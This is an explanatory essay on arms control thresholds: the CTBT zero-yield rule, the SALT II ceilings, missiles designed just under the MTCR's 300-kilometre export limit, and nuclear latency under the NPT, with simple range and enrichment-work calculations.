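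Early in the talks on the 1996 treaty, the nuclear powers wanted exemptions for small tests, ranging from a few pounds to more than a hundred tons of TNT equivalent. They eventually agreed on a *zero-yield* rule. The United States interprets this as banning any experiment that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small, but allowing experiments that compress plutonium without starting one. The treaty has never come into force because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

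A zero-yield rule avoids arguments over whether a test was 140 or 160 kilotons, but monitors may not detect very small violations. In October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, and he later accused Russia and China of testing in secret. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned American tests would not involve nuclear explosions. In February 2026 American officials accused China of conducting a small explosive test in June 2020 and muffling the shock. China denied it. The international body that monitors the treaty said it had found no event it could identify as a nuclear test, but its network is designed to detect explosions of about 500 tons or more.

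## Equal ceilings in the Vladivostok accord and SALT II

In November 1974 President Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev met at Vladivostok and agreed on the outline of a treaty to replace the Interim Agreement. Each country could have up to 2,400 *delivery vehicles* (ICBM launchers, submarine missile tubes and long-range bombers), of which up to 1,320 could be launchers for missiles with MIRVs. The limits would last until the end of 1985. President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed the finished treaty, SALT II, on 18 June 1979. It lowered the numbers slightly and, unlike SALT I, limited how many warheads each type of missile could carry.

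### Why both countries got the same number

The ceiling was well above what the United States planned to have. According to the Department of Defense, officials preparing for the talks in 1972 considered three ceilings: about 2,200 (the American level), 2,500 (the Soviet level), and 1,500. Kissinger expected the Soviet level to be the easiest to negotiate, but he wasn't sure Congress would pay for the buildup needed to match it.

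In October 1974 Brezhnev proposed ceilings of 2,400 missiles and bombers for the Soviet Union and 2,200 for the United States, to make up for British and French missile submarines. Kissinger told Ford that the extra 200 would give the Soviet Union no meaningful advantage. The planned American force was 1,976: 1,000 ICBMs, 736 submarine missiles and 240 B-1 bombers. To reach even 2,200, the United States would have to keep obsolete weapons or buy new ones, which Kissinger thought expensive and unnecessary. He still advised Ford to insist on equal numbers, because a lower American ceiling would hurt him politically. Brezhnev was willing to grant the Americans a right to 2,400 but expected them to promise not to use it.

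The ceiling was therefore 424 above what the United States planned to have, mostly because Ford could not accept a lower limit than Brezhnev's. Equality also raised the MIRV ceiling. In June 1974 Nixon had offered to extend the Interim Agreement to 1979 with 1,100 MIRVed launchers for the United States and 700 for the Soviet Union. The Vladivostok accord allowed each country 1,320, although for a longer period.

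### What the ceilings required

When they signed SALT II, the two governments exchanged statements of the strategic offensive arms they held. The table compares these holdings with each ceiling, using figures from the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. A negative number means the country had to make cuts.

| | Ceiling | United States, June 1979 | American headroom | Soviet Union, June 1979 | Soviet headroom |
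|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All delivery vehicles, at first | 2,400 | 2,283 | 117 | 2,504 | −104 |
| All delivery vehicles, by the end of 1981 | 2,250 | 2,283 | −33 | 2,504 | −254 |
| MIRVed missiles and bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 | 1,049 | 271 | 752 | 568 |
| MIRVed missiles | 1,200 | 1,046 | 154 | 752 | 448 |
| MIRVed ICBMs | 820 | 550 | 270 | 608 | 212 |

The Soviet Union had to give up about a tenth of its delivery vehicles. The United States could add some at first but then had to cut to slightly below its starting level. The treaty counted bombers in storage as well as those in service, so the Americans could probably have made their cut by scrapping old aircraft.

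The MIRV ceilings required no cuts and allowed the Soviet Union to increase its MIRVed missiles by 60 per cent and the United States to increase its own by 15 per cent. MIRVed missiles made a first strike more tempting, so the treaty was most permissive about the weapons whose growth most affected crisis stability.

### A target or a limit

Critics of Vladivostok complained that the accord gave both countries a target to build towards. Ford came close to saying so himself at a news conference on 2 December 1974. He announced that the two countries had put "a firm ceiling on the strategic arms race" (Ford Library, *President Ford's News Conference of December 2*). When a reporter asked whether defence spending would fall, Ford said it would not, and that within the limits of 2,400 and 1,320 the United States had "an obligation" to keep its forces "up to that level" (Ford Library transcript,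 1974). The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said more carefully that the country must keep its arsenal adequate within the agreed limits (The Press, *U.S. view of Vladivostok*, 1974).

The administration replied that the Soviet Union would otherwise have built more. At a National Security Council meeting on the day of the news conference, Ford said that the agreed levels were below every intelligence estimate of what the Soviet Union might deploy without an agreement. Defense Secretary Schlesinger added that they were below the numbers in the Interim Agreement. That was true for the Soviet Union, whose 2,358 permitted launchers and about 150 bombers came to roughly 2,500, but the American total under the same count was below 2,400.

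A ceiling also gave military planners a maximum to prepare for. Without one, they might have planned for the worst case they could imagine. In August 1975, with the talks stalled, Schlesinger told Ford that American estimates of future Soviet forces had taken SALT into account. If the talks failed, he wanted an extra $2 billion for strategic forces in the next budget to pay for more submarines, faster production of the B-1 and more than the planned 550 Minuteman III missiles. Schlesinger wanted many of these weapons anyway, so his memorandum may exaggerate what the accord saved, but it shows that the Pentagon expected to ask for more without a treaty.

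Carter's officials made a similar argument in 1979, in statements that the Heritage Foundation collected alongside those of their opponents. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, estimated that strategic forces would cost about $50 billion between 1980 and 1985 with the treaty and $60 billion to $80 billion without it. Leslie Gelb, a State Department official, expected annual spending to rise even with a treaty, by 20 to 40 per cent, compared with 50 to 60 per cent without one.

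Some opponents thought these savings were imaginary. John Lehman argued that the country only needed to restore the programmes Carter had cut in 1977. Eugene Rostow thought limits on numbers would push the Soviet Union towards better weapons, which would be no cheaper for the United States to match. He quoted George Seignious, the director of Carter's arms control agency, as saying that the agreement and the Soviet modernization it allowed were "going to require additional money". Paul Nitze, who had helped to negotiate SALT I, complained the limits were so high that they had nothing to do with effective arms control.

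The record up to 1979 does not support the fear that the United States would build up to the ceiling. The country had added no missile launchers since 1972, and stopped at 550 Minuteman IIIs as planned. Ford's "obligation" was useful for defending the budget, but it did not increase the number of launchers in those years.

### Carter's offer of deeper cuts

In March 1977 Carter sent his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, to Moscow with two proposals, which Matthew Oyos describes in an essay for *American Diplomacy*. One kept the structure of the Vladivostok accord but reduced the numbers by ten per cent. The other, which Carter preferred, called for much deeper cuts that would leave neither country able to destroy the other's missiles in a first strike. It also restricted missile tests and the deployment of new missiles. Carter wanted a five-year ban on all nuclear explosions to accompany it.

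Brezhnev's government rejected both proposals. Carter had announced them publicly before presenting them, and Soviet leaders suspected he wanted a propaganda victory. They also resented his criticism of their human rights record and his readiness to set aside an accord that had taken years to negotiate. Oyos argues that Carter treated the talks as a formality, as if any responsible leader would accept deep cuts once someone made a serious offer.

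Soviet leaders also had military reasons for the refusal. They relied heavily on land-based missiles and worried about British, French and Chinese nuclear weapons as well as American ones. A lower common ceiling would also have required larger cuts from them than from the United States. On the 1979 figures, lowering the ceiling by ten per cent, from 2,400 to 2,160, would have meant scrapping 344 Soviet delivery vehicles and 123 American ones.

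The final treaty was closer to Carter's modest proposal than seemed likely after the Soviet refusal. The overall ceiling fell by only 150, but the limit on MIRVed missiles fell from 1,320 to 1,200, a cut of about nine per cent. At the signing in Vienna, Carter asked Brezhnev for further cuts of five per cent a year and a later treaty with limits at half the SALT II level. Brezhnev refused the annual cuts and made no commitment on the later treaty.

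### Limits on warheads and new missiles

SALT II limited each existing type of ICBM to the number of warheads already tested on it by 1 May 1979, though it did not cap the total number of warheads. The limit per missile was ten for the SS-18, the largest Soviet missile, and six for the SS-19. Submarine missiles could carry no more than 14, the number the Americans had tested on Poseidon.

These limits prevented growth in warheads per missile that the launcher ceilings would have allowed, though they did not remove any warheads. *The Selling of SALT* (Christman, 1979) cites estimates that an SS-18 could carry as many as 40 warheads. The Soviet Union had about 300 heavy missiles, which could carry 3,000 warheads at ten each or 12,000 at 40 each. The higher figure reflects the missile's estimated capacity and is not evidence that Soviet planners intended to build that many. The United States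 accepted a tighter restriction on the Minuteman III. It had tested the missile with seven warheads but promised to keep to the three it had deployed, which ruled out 2,200 additional warheads on 550 missiles.

Because nobody could count warheads inside a silo, the treaty counted every missile of a type as MIRVed once a country had tested that type with MIRVs. The same rule applied to every launcher of a type built to fire those missiles. The treaty also banned a missile from making more release manoeuvres during a test than its permitted number of warheads, because a crew could otherwise rehearse for a larger load without carrying it.

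Even so, the permitted growth was large. If the Soviet Union had filled its allowance of 820 MIRVed ICBMs with 300 SS-18s and 520 SS-19s, those missiles would have carried 6,120 warheads, more than the roughly 5,000 in its entire long-range arsenal at the start of 1979.

Each country could test and deploy only one new type of ICBM, which had to be light and could carry up to ten warheads. A missile counted as new if its length, diameter, launch weight or throw weight differed from an existing type by more than five per cent, or if it had a different number of stages or kind of fuel. SALT II also settled two disputes from 1972. It limited the increase in a silo's volume to 32 per cent, the figure the Americans had earlier announced on their own. It also defined a heavy missile as any missile heavier than the SS-19, which had caused the dispute and now set the upper limit for light missiles.

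SALT II did not limit missile accuracy. Christman, an army officer who had served on the National Security Council staff and supported the treaty, explains that American satellites and other sensors could measure a missile's size and weight but not the quality of its gyroscopes and computers. Engineers could so fit better guidance to an existing missile without making it a "new type". He adds that a freeze on accuracy would have looked to Soviet negotiators like an attempt to preserve an American lead. By the time Carter's officials understood the problem, the Soviet Union was already deploying missiles accurate enough to threaten many of the Minuteman silos.

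Two other weapons, the Soviet Backfire bomber and the long-range cruise missile, were mostly outside the limits. The treaty did not count the Backfire, a medium-range bomber that some Americans thought could reach the United States. Brezhnev promised in writing not to increase its production, then about 30 a year, which would still have added nearly 200 by the end of 1985. In 1975 the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, had complained that the Americans wanted "11,000 free warheads" on cruise missiles carried by bombers. He said the Soviet Union would have to spend more on air defence and on a cruise missile of its own, which it had not planned to do.

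SALT II partly met that complaint by counting bombers with long-range cruise missiles under the 1,320 ceiling and limiting each bomber of an existing type to 20 such missiles. A separate protocol banned deploying these missiles on land or at sea until the end of 1981. The ban barely constrained the Americans, because their land- and sea-based versions would not be ready before it expired.

### The MX and the ratification debate

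Christman begins his defence of the treaty by answering the charge that it was "arms legitimation" instead of arms limitation. He says it covered more weapons than SALT I, required the Soviet Union to dismantle some, and prohibited several kinds that neither side had yet deployed. But to win over sceptics, he then lists the new American weapons it allowed. One was the MX, a large ICBM that its supporters wanted to move among several sites so that Soviet missiles could not destroy it in its silo.

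The MX was an obvious candidate for the one new type of ICBM the treaty allowed. American negotiators had protected it by securing a statement that mobile missiles would count under the ordinary ceilings once the protocol expired, unless both countries agreed to ban them. In 1975, Schlesinger had opposed a ban on mobile missiles partly because he feared that Congress would then refuse to fund research on an American one.

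Carter told Congress that the United States had to modernize its forces with or without SALT II, and that the treaty made this "easier, surer and less expensive". Many opponents feared instead that Americans would feel safe and fail to build what the treaty allowed. Paul Warnke, a leading advocate of arms control who had directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, often replied by citing the arsenal's growth under SALT I as a reason to trust SALT II. He said the country had added nearly three warheads a day, but the Pentagon's published estimates suggest about half that rate.

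Support for the MX predated SALT II. Schlesinger defended the right to build it in December 1974, and the next year he wanted to speed up work on a large mobile missile if the talks failed. The growing threat to Minuteman gave the Pentagon a reason to want the MX whether or not the talks succeeded. SALT II did nothing to remove that threat, and by allowing one new missile it gave the MX a recognized place in American plans. Christman himself regretted that the negotiators had not made such a missile unnecessary.

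### Observing an unratified treaty

Carter sent SALT II to the Senate in June 1979. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, he asked the Senate to delay its debate, and it never voted on the treaty. He still said the United States would comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement. President Ronald Reagan continued the policy in 1982, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, although he later accused the Soviet Union of breaking its commitment.

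Because the treaty never came into force, the schedule for dismantling weapons never began. The Soviet Union retired older missiles as it deployed new ones and kept its total near 2,504, so it did not make the reduction of 254 that had been the treaty's clearest achievement.

The MIRV ceilings eventually did restrict the United States, which used up the room left under them as it put Trident missiles on submarines and cruise missiles on bombers. It had begun both programmes before the treaty. In 1985 a new Trident submarine with 24 tubes would have taken the country past the limit of 1,200 MIRVed missiles, so Reagan ordered the navy to dismantle the 16 tubes of an older submarine.

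In May 1986, five months after SALT II would have expired, Reagan announced that he would no longer base decisions about American forces on its limits. He said he did not expect the number of American weapons to grow appreciably, and that the United States would not deploy more delivery vehicles or ballistic missile warheads than the Soviet Union. That November the air force fitted a 131st B-52 bomber with cruise missiles, which took the United States over the 1,320 ceiling.

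## Missiles built just under the 300-kilometre export threshold

In April 1987 the United States and six allies agreed to restrict exports of missiles that could deliver a nuclear weapon. Under the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), governments should almost never export a missile that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Russia, China, Israel, Turkey and Ukraine have each developed a missile with a listed range of 280 kilometres.

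### What the exporters agreed

The MTCR is an understanding among exporters, not a treaty. It does not ban anyone from building or owning missiles, and it has no inspectors. Speier (1995), who took part in the negotiations as a Pentagon official, recounts them in *The Missile Technology Control Regime*. The United States founded the regime with Canada, France, West Germany, Italy, Japan and Britain. It now has 35 members, which apply common guidelines through their own export laws. The published guidelines leave each decision to the "sole and sovereign judgement" of the exporting government.

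The guidelines divide exports into two categories. Category I covers complete rockets, cruise missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, along with their most important parts, such as rocket stages. Governments apply a "strong presumption to deny" these exports, whatever the buyer's purpose, and ban the export of factories for making them. Category II covers less sensitive parts and materials, which governments consider case by case.

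After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had designed chemical and biological warheads for its missiles. Such warheads can weigh much less than a nuclear weapon, so the members added missiles with a range of 300 kilometres or more to Category II, regardless of payload. They also extended the strong presumption of denial to missiles of any size that they believe a buyer intends to use to deliver weapons of mass destruction. A 280-kilometre missile with an ordinary explosive warhead is still outside both categories.

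Spector (2018), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, reports Speier's explanation that the 500-kilogram threshold was based on the approximate weight of a relatively crude nuclear weapon, and the 300-kilometre threshold on the distance that mattered in the smallest regions where a nuclear war seemed likely. Bowen (1997), in *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, adds that the negotiators were thinking mainly of the Middle East. According to Ozga (1994), in *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime*, the Canadian government also considered 300 kilometres a convenient and achievable figure for export controls.

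The founders left out manned aircraft, which can carry heavier bombs much farther. An American official said at the time that nobody could control the aircraft market as effectively, because it had existed for decades and was worth tens of billions of dollars a year.

### How close 280 kilometres is to 300

Because a ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, its range depends mostly on its speed when the engine stops, a moment called burnout. For a rough estimate, suppose that the Earth is flat, that there is no air, and that burnout happens at ground level. The missile then flies farthest at an angle of 45 degrees, and its range is

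*R* = *v*² / *g*,

where *v* is the burnout speed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. A range of 280 kilometres requires a speed of √(9.81 × 280,000), or about 1,657 metres per second. A range of 300 kilometres requires about 1,716. The missile on the restricted side of the threshold needs to be only 3.5 per cent faster.

A lighter warhead can easily supply the extra speed. In the same simplified world, the speed a rocket gains is

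*v* = *u* × ln(*m*<sub>0</sub> / *m*<sub>1</sub>),

where *u* is the speed of its exhaust, *m*<sub>0</sub> is its mass at launch and *m*<sub>1</sub> is its mass at burnout. Take an invented missile with 2,000 kilograms of fuel, 1,300 kilograms of casing and engine, a 700-kilogram warhead and an exhaust speed of 2,400 metres per second. Its mass falls from 4,000 kilograms to 2,000, it reaches 1,664 metres per second, and it flies 282 kilometres. With a 500-kilogram warhead, its mass falls from 3,800 kilograms to 1,800, and it flies 328 kilometres.

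The manufacturer could therefore truthfully advertise a range of 282 kilometres for a missile that belongs in Category I. An export official cannot rely on the advertised range and has to work out how far the missile could fly with a different payload.

Cruise missiles cause a similar problem. Their engines run all the way to the target, so their range depends partly on the route and altitude. In the late 1990s Britain caused a dispute by agreeing to supply the United Arab Emirates with the Black Shaheen cruise missile. The members later tightened the rules so that range is calculated for the most fuel-efficient flight.

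### The Iskander-E

Russia designed the Iskander for its own army and exports a shorter-range version, the Iskander-E. *9K720 Iskander (SS-26)*, an entry in a database kept by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, lists the army's missile with a range of 400 to 500 kilometres and a payload of 480 to 700 kilograms. The export version carries 480 kilograms for 280 kilometres, just below the export thresholds of 500 kilograms and 300 kilometres.

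The two missiles weigh almost the same at launch, so the export version's shorter range does not come from a smaller rocket. CSIS lists the army's version at 3,750 kilograms, and RussianSpaceWeb's *Iskander short-range ballistic missile* lists the export version at 3,800. CSIS also reports the export missile's accuracy at 300 kilometres, which is farther than its stated range. The 300-kilometre figure may be rounded, but it is a reason to treat the official range with some caution.

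Russia first displayed the Iskander-E for sale in 1999, four years after it joined the MTCR. Armenia became the first buyer in 2016, and Algeria bought 48 launchers the next year. Russia was already producing a longer-range version by then, and without the threshold it could probably have sold that one instead. If so, the regime reduced the range of the missiles the buyers received. However, members can make exceptions for allies, and the Arms Control Association lists the Russian army's longer-range version in service in Belarus.

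The army's version of the Iskander was subject to a different limit, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Design work began after the treaty had eliminated the Iskander's predecessor, the Oka.

### BrahMos before and after India joined

India and Russia jointly developed the BrahMos supersonic cruise missile and gave it a stated range of 290 kilometres. The online journal South Asian Voices attributes this range to the MTCR, which it describes as prohibiting exports to India of missiles with a range above 300 kilometres. The MTCR's guidelines prohibit very little, but Russia was a member and India was not, so Russia would have had to explain a longer-range missile to the other members.

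India joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016. Within about a year, India and Russia extended the range of BrahMos to 450 kilometres and planned to double it. The speed of the change suggests the original design had room for more range, though the designers may also have prepared the improvements in advance.

Ozga points out that members still control exports to one another, although many assume that a fellow member is a safer customer. Joining therefore did not entitle India to every export it wanted. India could keep its existing long-range missiles, although the United States had demanded that several other applicants give up theirs.

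Russia and India had chosen the 290-kilometre range because of restrictions on supplying India, and India continued to offer that version abroad. South Asian Voices reported plans to sell it in at least 15 markets, including Vietnam and Indonesia.

The threshold held back this one missile for years but did little to limit India's overall reach. India built its Agni ballistic missiles itself, and the Agni-II can fly more than 2,000 kilometres. Spector credits the regime with delaying India's long-range rockets in the 1990s.

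### South Korea's agreements with the United States

South Korea tested a ballistic missile in 1978, which was one of the events that alarmed American officials about the spread of missiles. In a separate agreement with the United States in 1979, South Korea accepted a limit of 180 kilometres on the range of missiles it could develop.

By 1995 South Korea wanted a longer range for its missiles because of North Korea's missiles. Bowen and Porteous (1996) reported in *Ballistic, Cruise Missile, and Missile Defense Systems* that the South Korean government had suggested it might use MTCR membership as grounds for leaving the 180-kilometre agreement. They called this paradoxical because a larger membership was supposed to restrain missiles.

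In 2001 the two governments agreed on new guidelines that raised the limit to 300 kilometres, and the United States announced the same day that it would support South Korea's MTCR membership. According to the Arms Control Association's *S. Korea, U.S. Agree on Missile Guidelines, MTCR Membership* (2001), the United States had since 1993 required new members without nuclear weapons to give up all missiles above the export threshold. The export threshold had therefore also become a limit on the missiles these countries could possess. The new guidelines allowed South Korea to extend the range of its missiles by 120 kilometres.

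This is the clearest example of legitimization among the missile cases. South Korea used an international standard to argue for missiles that its ally had previously refused to allow. But North Korea's missiles gave South Korea a strong reason to want such missiles regardless of the standard, and it would probably have built them sooner without a bilateral limit.

The agreement also left the range of cruise missiles with light payloads uncapped. The Nautilus Institute, a research organization, describes a South Korean cruise missile that carries only a light payload but has a range of 1,500 kilometres, five times the limit for ballistic missiles. A planned South Korean drone ran into a problem because a crew could replace some of its 2,000 kilograms of fuel with a 500-kilogram warhead and still fly it more than 300 kilometres.

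As North Korea improved its weapons, the United States repeatedly relaxed the limits. In 2012 it agreed to a range of 800 kilometres with a 500-kilogram warhead, and in 2017 it agreed to remove the limit on warhead weight. Presidents Joe Biden and Moon Jae-in ended the guidelines in May 2021. South Korea's missiles closely followed the successive limits. The Arms Control Association lists the Hyunmoo-1 with a range of 180 kilometres and the later Hyunmoo-2C with a range of 800.

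### Iraq's 150-kilometre limit

In 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council banned Iraq from possessing missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. Unlike the MTCR's members, the Security Council had inspectors to enforce its rule. The ban still let Iraq develop shorter-range missiles, which required many of the same engineers, engines and test sites as the banned ones.

Iraq built two missiles close to the limit, the Al Samoud II and the Al Fat'h. In January 2003 the chief inspector, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that Iraq had tested the first to 183 kilometres and the second to 161. Iraqi officials replied that the test missiles had flown too far because they were lighter than finished weapons. This was physically possible, since a missile flies farther with a lighter warhead, but it did not persuade the inspectors, who ruled that both types broke the limit.

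By the flat-Earth estimate, a missile needs a burnout speed about 10 per cent higher to fly 183 kilometres than to fly 150. For the Al Fat'h, the difference was less than 4 per cent. A government that designs missiles so close to a limit can cross it by accident, and inspectors may not be able to tell whether it meant to. Iraq's record made an innocent explanation less likely. Bowen and Porteous reported that Iraq had admitted in 1995 to making engines for Scuds, Soviet missiles with twice the permitted range, and that UN officials accused it of secretly buying technology for long-range missiles.

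Iraq began destroying its Al Samoud II missiles under UN supervision on 1 March 2003. By the time the inspectors withdrew, shortly before the American-led invasion, it had destroyed only two-thirds of the missiles it had declared, according to the Arms Control Association.

### Missiles sold and missiles stopped

The Arms Control Association's list of ballistic missiles has a cluster just under the threshold. Besides the Iskander-E, the list gives a range of 280 kilometres for China's DF-11, Israel's LORA, Turkey's Bora-1 and Ukraine's Hrim-2, and 290 for Pakistan's Ghaznavi. No missile on the list has a maximum range between 301 and 349 kilometres. These are public estimates, and some may repeat what the manufacturers claimed.

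The threshold explains only some of the missiles with ranges near 300 kilometres. The Soviet Union had been exporting the Scud-B, whose range sources give as about 280 or 300 kilometres, long before 1987. Bowen writes that China developed the M-11, the export name of the DF-11, during the 1980s, so its designers may have been copying the Scud-B's range before they knew of any export threshold. The later missiles are better evidence that designers built up to the limit, as interwar navies had done with 10,000-ton cruisers and chip companies would later do with American export limits.

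Greater accuracy also made missiles below the threshold more dangerous, and the range and payload limits did not restrict it. The Iskander-E lands within about 200 metres of its target, on a standard measure of accuracy, using only its own instruments. Satellite guidance reduces this to 50 metres, and an optional camera system to between 10 and 20. A missile that accurate can destroy a particular building with ordinary explosives. The founders chose the 500-kilogram payload limit because they were worried about crude nuclear weapons, so they had not set out to prevent this danger.

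The regime's main achievement was helping to stop several longer-range programmes. The largest was the Condor II, a missile with a planned range of 800 to 1,000 kilometres that Argentina was developing with Egypt and Iraq. In 1988 American intelligence learned that the project was meant to supply Egypt and Iraq with 200 missiles each. West European companies, some from countries that had already joined the MTCR, had been helping to build it. The partners abandoned it in 1990. By comparison, Algeria's 48 Iskander-E launchers can hold 96 missiles at a time, each with about a third of the Condor II's planned range.

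Spector also lists programmes that Taiwan, Brazil and South Africa ended in the early 1990s, and the missiles that several East European countries and Libya later agreed to give up. He acknowledges that other events helped in almost every case, including changes of government and the collapse of the Soviet Union. The regime gave diplomats a common standard to insist on when such opportunities arose. Bowen concluded that it had dramatically slowed the spread of missiles by making them more expensive and more politically damaging to develop.

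The regime did not stop the most determined countries. North Korea, Iran, Pakistan, India and Israel all expanded their missile forces while outside it. China was not a member either, and its sale of missiles with a range of 2,700 kilometres to Saudi Arabia became public in 1988. That sale suggests what exporters might have supplied without restraints.

There is little evidence that the threshold increased the total number of missiles. Buyers wanted short-range missiles before 1987, and Ozga noted in 1994 that the regime's members regularly exported smaller systems. The threshold probably prevented some sales and redirected some demand from longer-range missiles to those just below 300 kilometres. Many of the countries that bought the shorter-range missiles would otherwise have bought longer-range ones, or none.

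### Drones and the American reinterpretations

The MTCR's rules have always covered drones. A large military drone such as the American Reaper falls in Category I because it far exceeds both the range and payload thresholds, while a piloted fighter aircraft does not fall in that category. American manufacturers spent years lobbying for easier drone exports, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*.

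The American government changed how it applied the rules to drones instead of building them just below the threshold. In July 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would treat selected Category I drones as Category II if they could not fly faster than 800 kilometres per hour. It had proposed a similar change in 2018. In *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020), Christopher Ford, the assistant secretary of state responsible, defended the decision as a national way of applying the presumption of denial. President Biden kept the policy (Congressional Research Service, *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*), and in 2025 his administration allowed more flexibility over Category I exports.

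In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review exports of advanced military drones as it does those of fighter aircraft. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* cites a Reuters report that this could allow the sale of more than 100 Reapers to Saudi Arabia. The MTCR's founders had exempted manned aircraft because they thought the market was too large to control. The United States was now treating drones similarly, and it did not need the other members' consent because each government decides on its own exports.

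The Commerce Department, which controls civilian exports, made smaller changes in 2026. In January it let companies ship some civilian drones with a range of 300 kilometres or more to close allies without an individual licence if they met certain conditions. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Streamlines Licensing Requirements For Certain Civil UAV Exports* (2026) notes that drones able to carry 500 kilograms that far did not qualify.

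A second rule took effect on 13 August. Previously, a drone that could fly for 30 minutes might need a licence on national security grounds. The department raised that threshold to three hours, so companies can now export most drones that fly for less time than that to most countries without a licence if their range is under 300 kilometres, according to Mondaq's *Critical Updates To Certain U.S. Export Controls For UAVs*. A drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour covers 300 kilometres in three hours, so designers of faster drones will reach the range limit first and have a new reason to stay just under it.

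The American government may loosen its missile controls too. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, reported in *白宫：美国拟简化对盟国的武器出口* (2026) that a White House defence-industry strategy published that August leaves open a further easing of limits on missile technology for the closest allies. Some American analysts want a larger change. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* argues that supplying more capable American missiles and drones to selected countries would improve security, and that the strong presumption of denial stands in the way.

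## Nuclear latency and hedging under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, bars nearly every country from making nuclear weapons but not from making the material inside them. A member can enrich uranium or extract plutonium for civilian use, and so come within months of a bomb without clearly breaking the treaty. Scholars call this ability *nuclear latency*, and they call it *hedging* when a government keeps or expands the ability as insurance.

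### What the treaty forbids and what inspectors check

Five countries had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lets them keep their weapons but commits them, in Article VI, to negotiate toward disarmament. Under Article II, every other member promises "not to manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices". The treaty does not define "manufacture", so a government can stop a step short of a weapon.

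Article IV protects members' "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as they comply with Articles I and II. It also commits them to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge.

Article III requires members without nuclear weapons to accept *safeguards*, the inspections and accounting of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the declaration with visits, seals and cameras. They try to detect in time any diversion of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb. The agency sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. Safeguards do not limit how much of this material a country may produce.

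A member can also leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests. It could legally stockpile nuclear material, withdraw, and then make weapons from it. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, although it had broken its safeguards agreement long before it left.

### The disputed right to enrich

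Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while weapon-grade uranium is usually above 90 per cent, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. The other route to a bomb is *reprocessing*, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. Its civilian purpose is to recycle the fuel, but only a few countries have pursued reprocessing, according to the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute.

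Article IV mentions neither enrichment nor reprocessing. Iran and many developing countries read the right to "production" of nuclear energy as including enrichment, and other parts of the treaty support that reading. Article III, for example, sets conditions on supplying non-nuclear states with equipment "especially designed or prepared" to produce fissile material. The negotiators would have had little reason to regulate that trade if the treaty barred those states from owning the equipment.

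American officials accepted much of this reading at first. In July 1968 William Foster, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told senators that neither enrichment nor a stockpile of fissile material would violate Article II if it belonged to a peaceful programme under safeguards, but that building a component useful only in a bomb would.

Later American governments denied that the treaty contains a specific right to enrich. They stressed that the right in Article IV depends on Article II, so a country that enriches to keep a weapons option open cannot rely on it. They also argued that a country can use nuclear energy by importing its fuel. When Iran and six powers reached an interim agreement in November 2013, Iranian leaders announced that the powers had recognized their right to enrich, and Secretary of State John Kerry said they had not. The argument continued after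 the final agreement of 2015. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta 2019) reports that some people thought the agreement had codified a right that had always been vague.

The treaty's text gives good support to the claim that a member may own an enrichment plant under safeguards, but much less to the claim that other countries must sell it one or may not attach conditions to a sale.

### How much of the work comes before weapon grade

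Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in *separative work units* (SWU). A plant divides its feed uranium into a smaller enriched part, the product, and a larger depleted part, the tails. The work *S* is

*S* = *P* × *V*(*x*<sub>p</sub>) + *W* × *V*(*x*<sub>w</sub>) − *F* × *V*(*x*<sub>f</sub>),

where *P*, *W* and *F* are the masses of product, tails and feed in kilograms, and each *x* is the share of uranium-235 in that material. The function *V* is

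*V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) × ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)).

No uranium disappears, so the feed needed for each kilogram of product is (*x*<sub>p</sub> − *x*<sub>w</sub>) / (*x*<sub>f</sub> − *x*<sub>w</sub>).

Suppose a plant enriches natural uranium from 0.711 per cent to produce one kilogram at 90 per cent, leaving tails of 0.3 per cent at every step. The table shows how much uranium is left at each enrichment level and how much of the work the plant has done by then.

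| Enrichment | Uranium remaining (kg) | Work done so far (SWU) | Share of total work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 218.2 | 0 | 0% |
| 4% | 24.2 | 127.9 | 66% |
| 20% | 4.6 | 174.5 | 90% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 188.4 | 98% |
| 90% | 1.0 | 192.9 | 100% |

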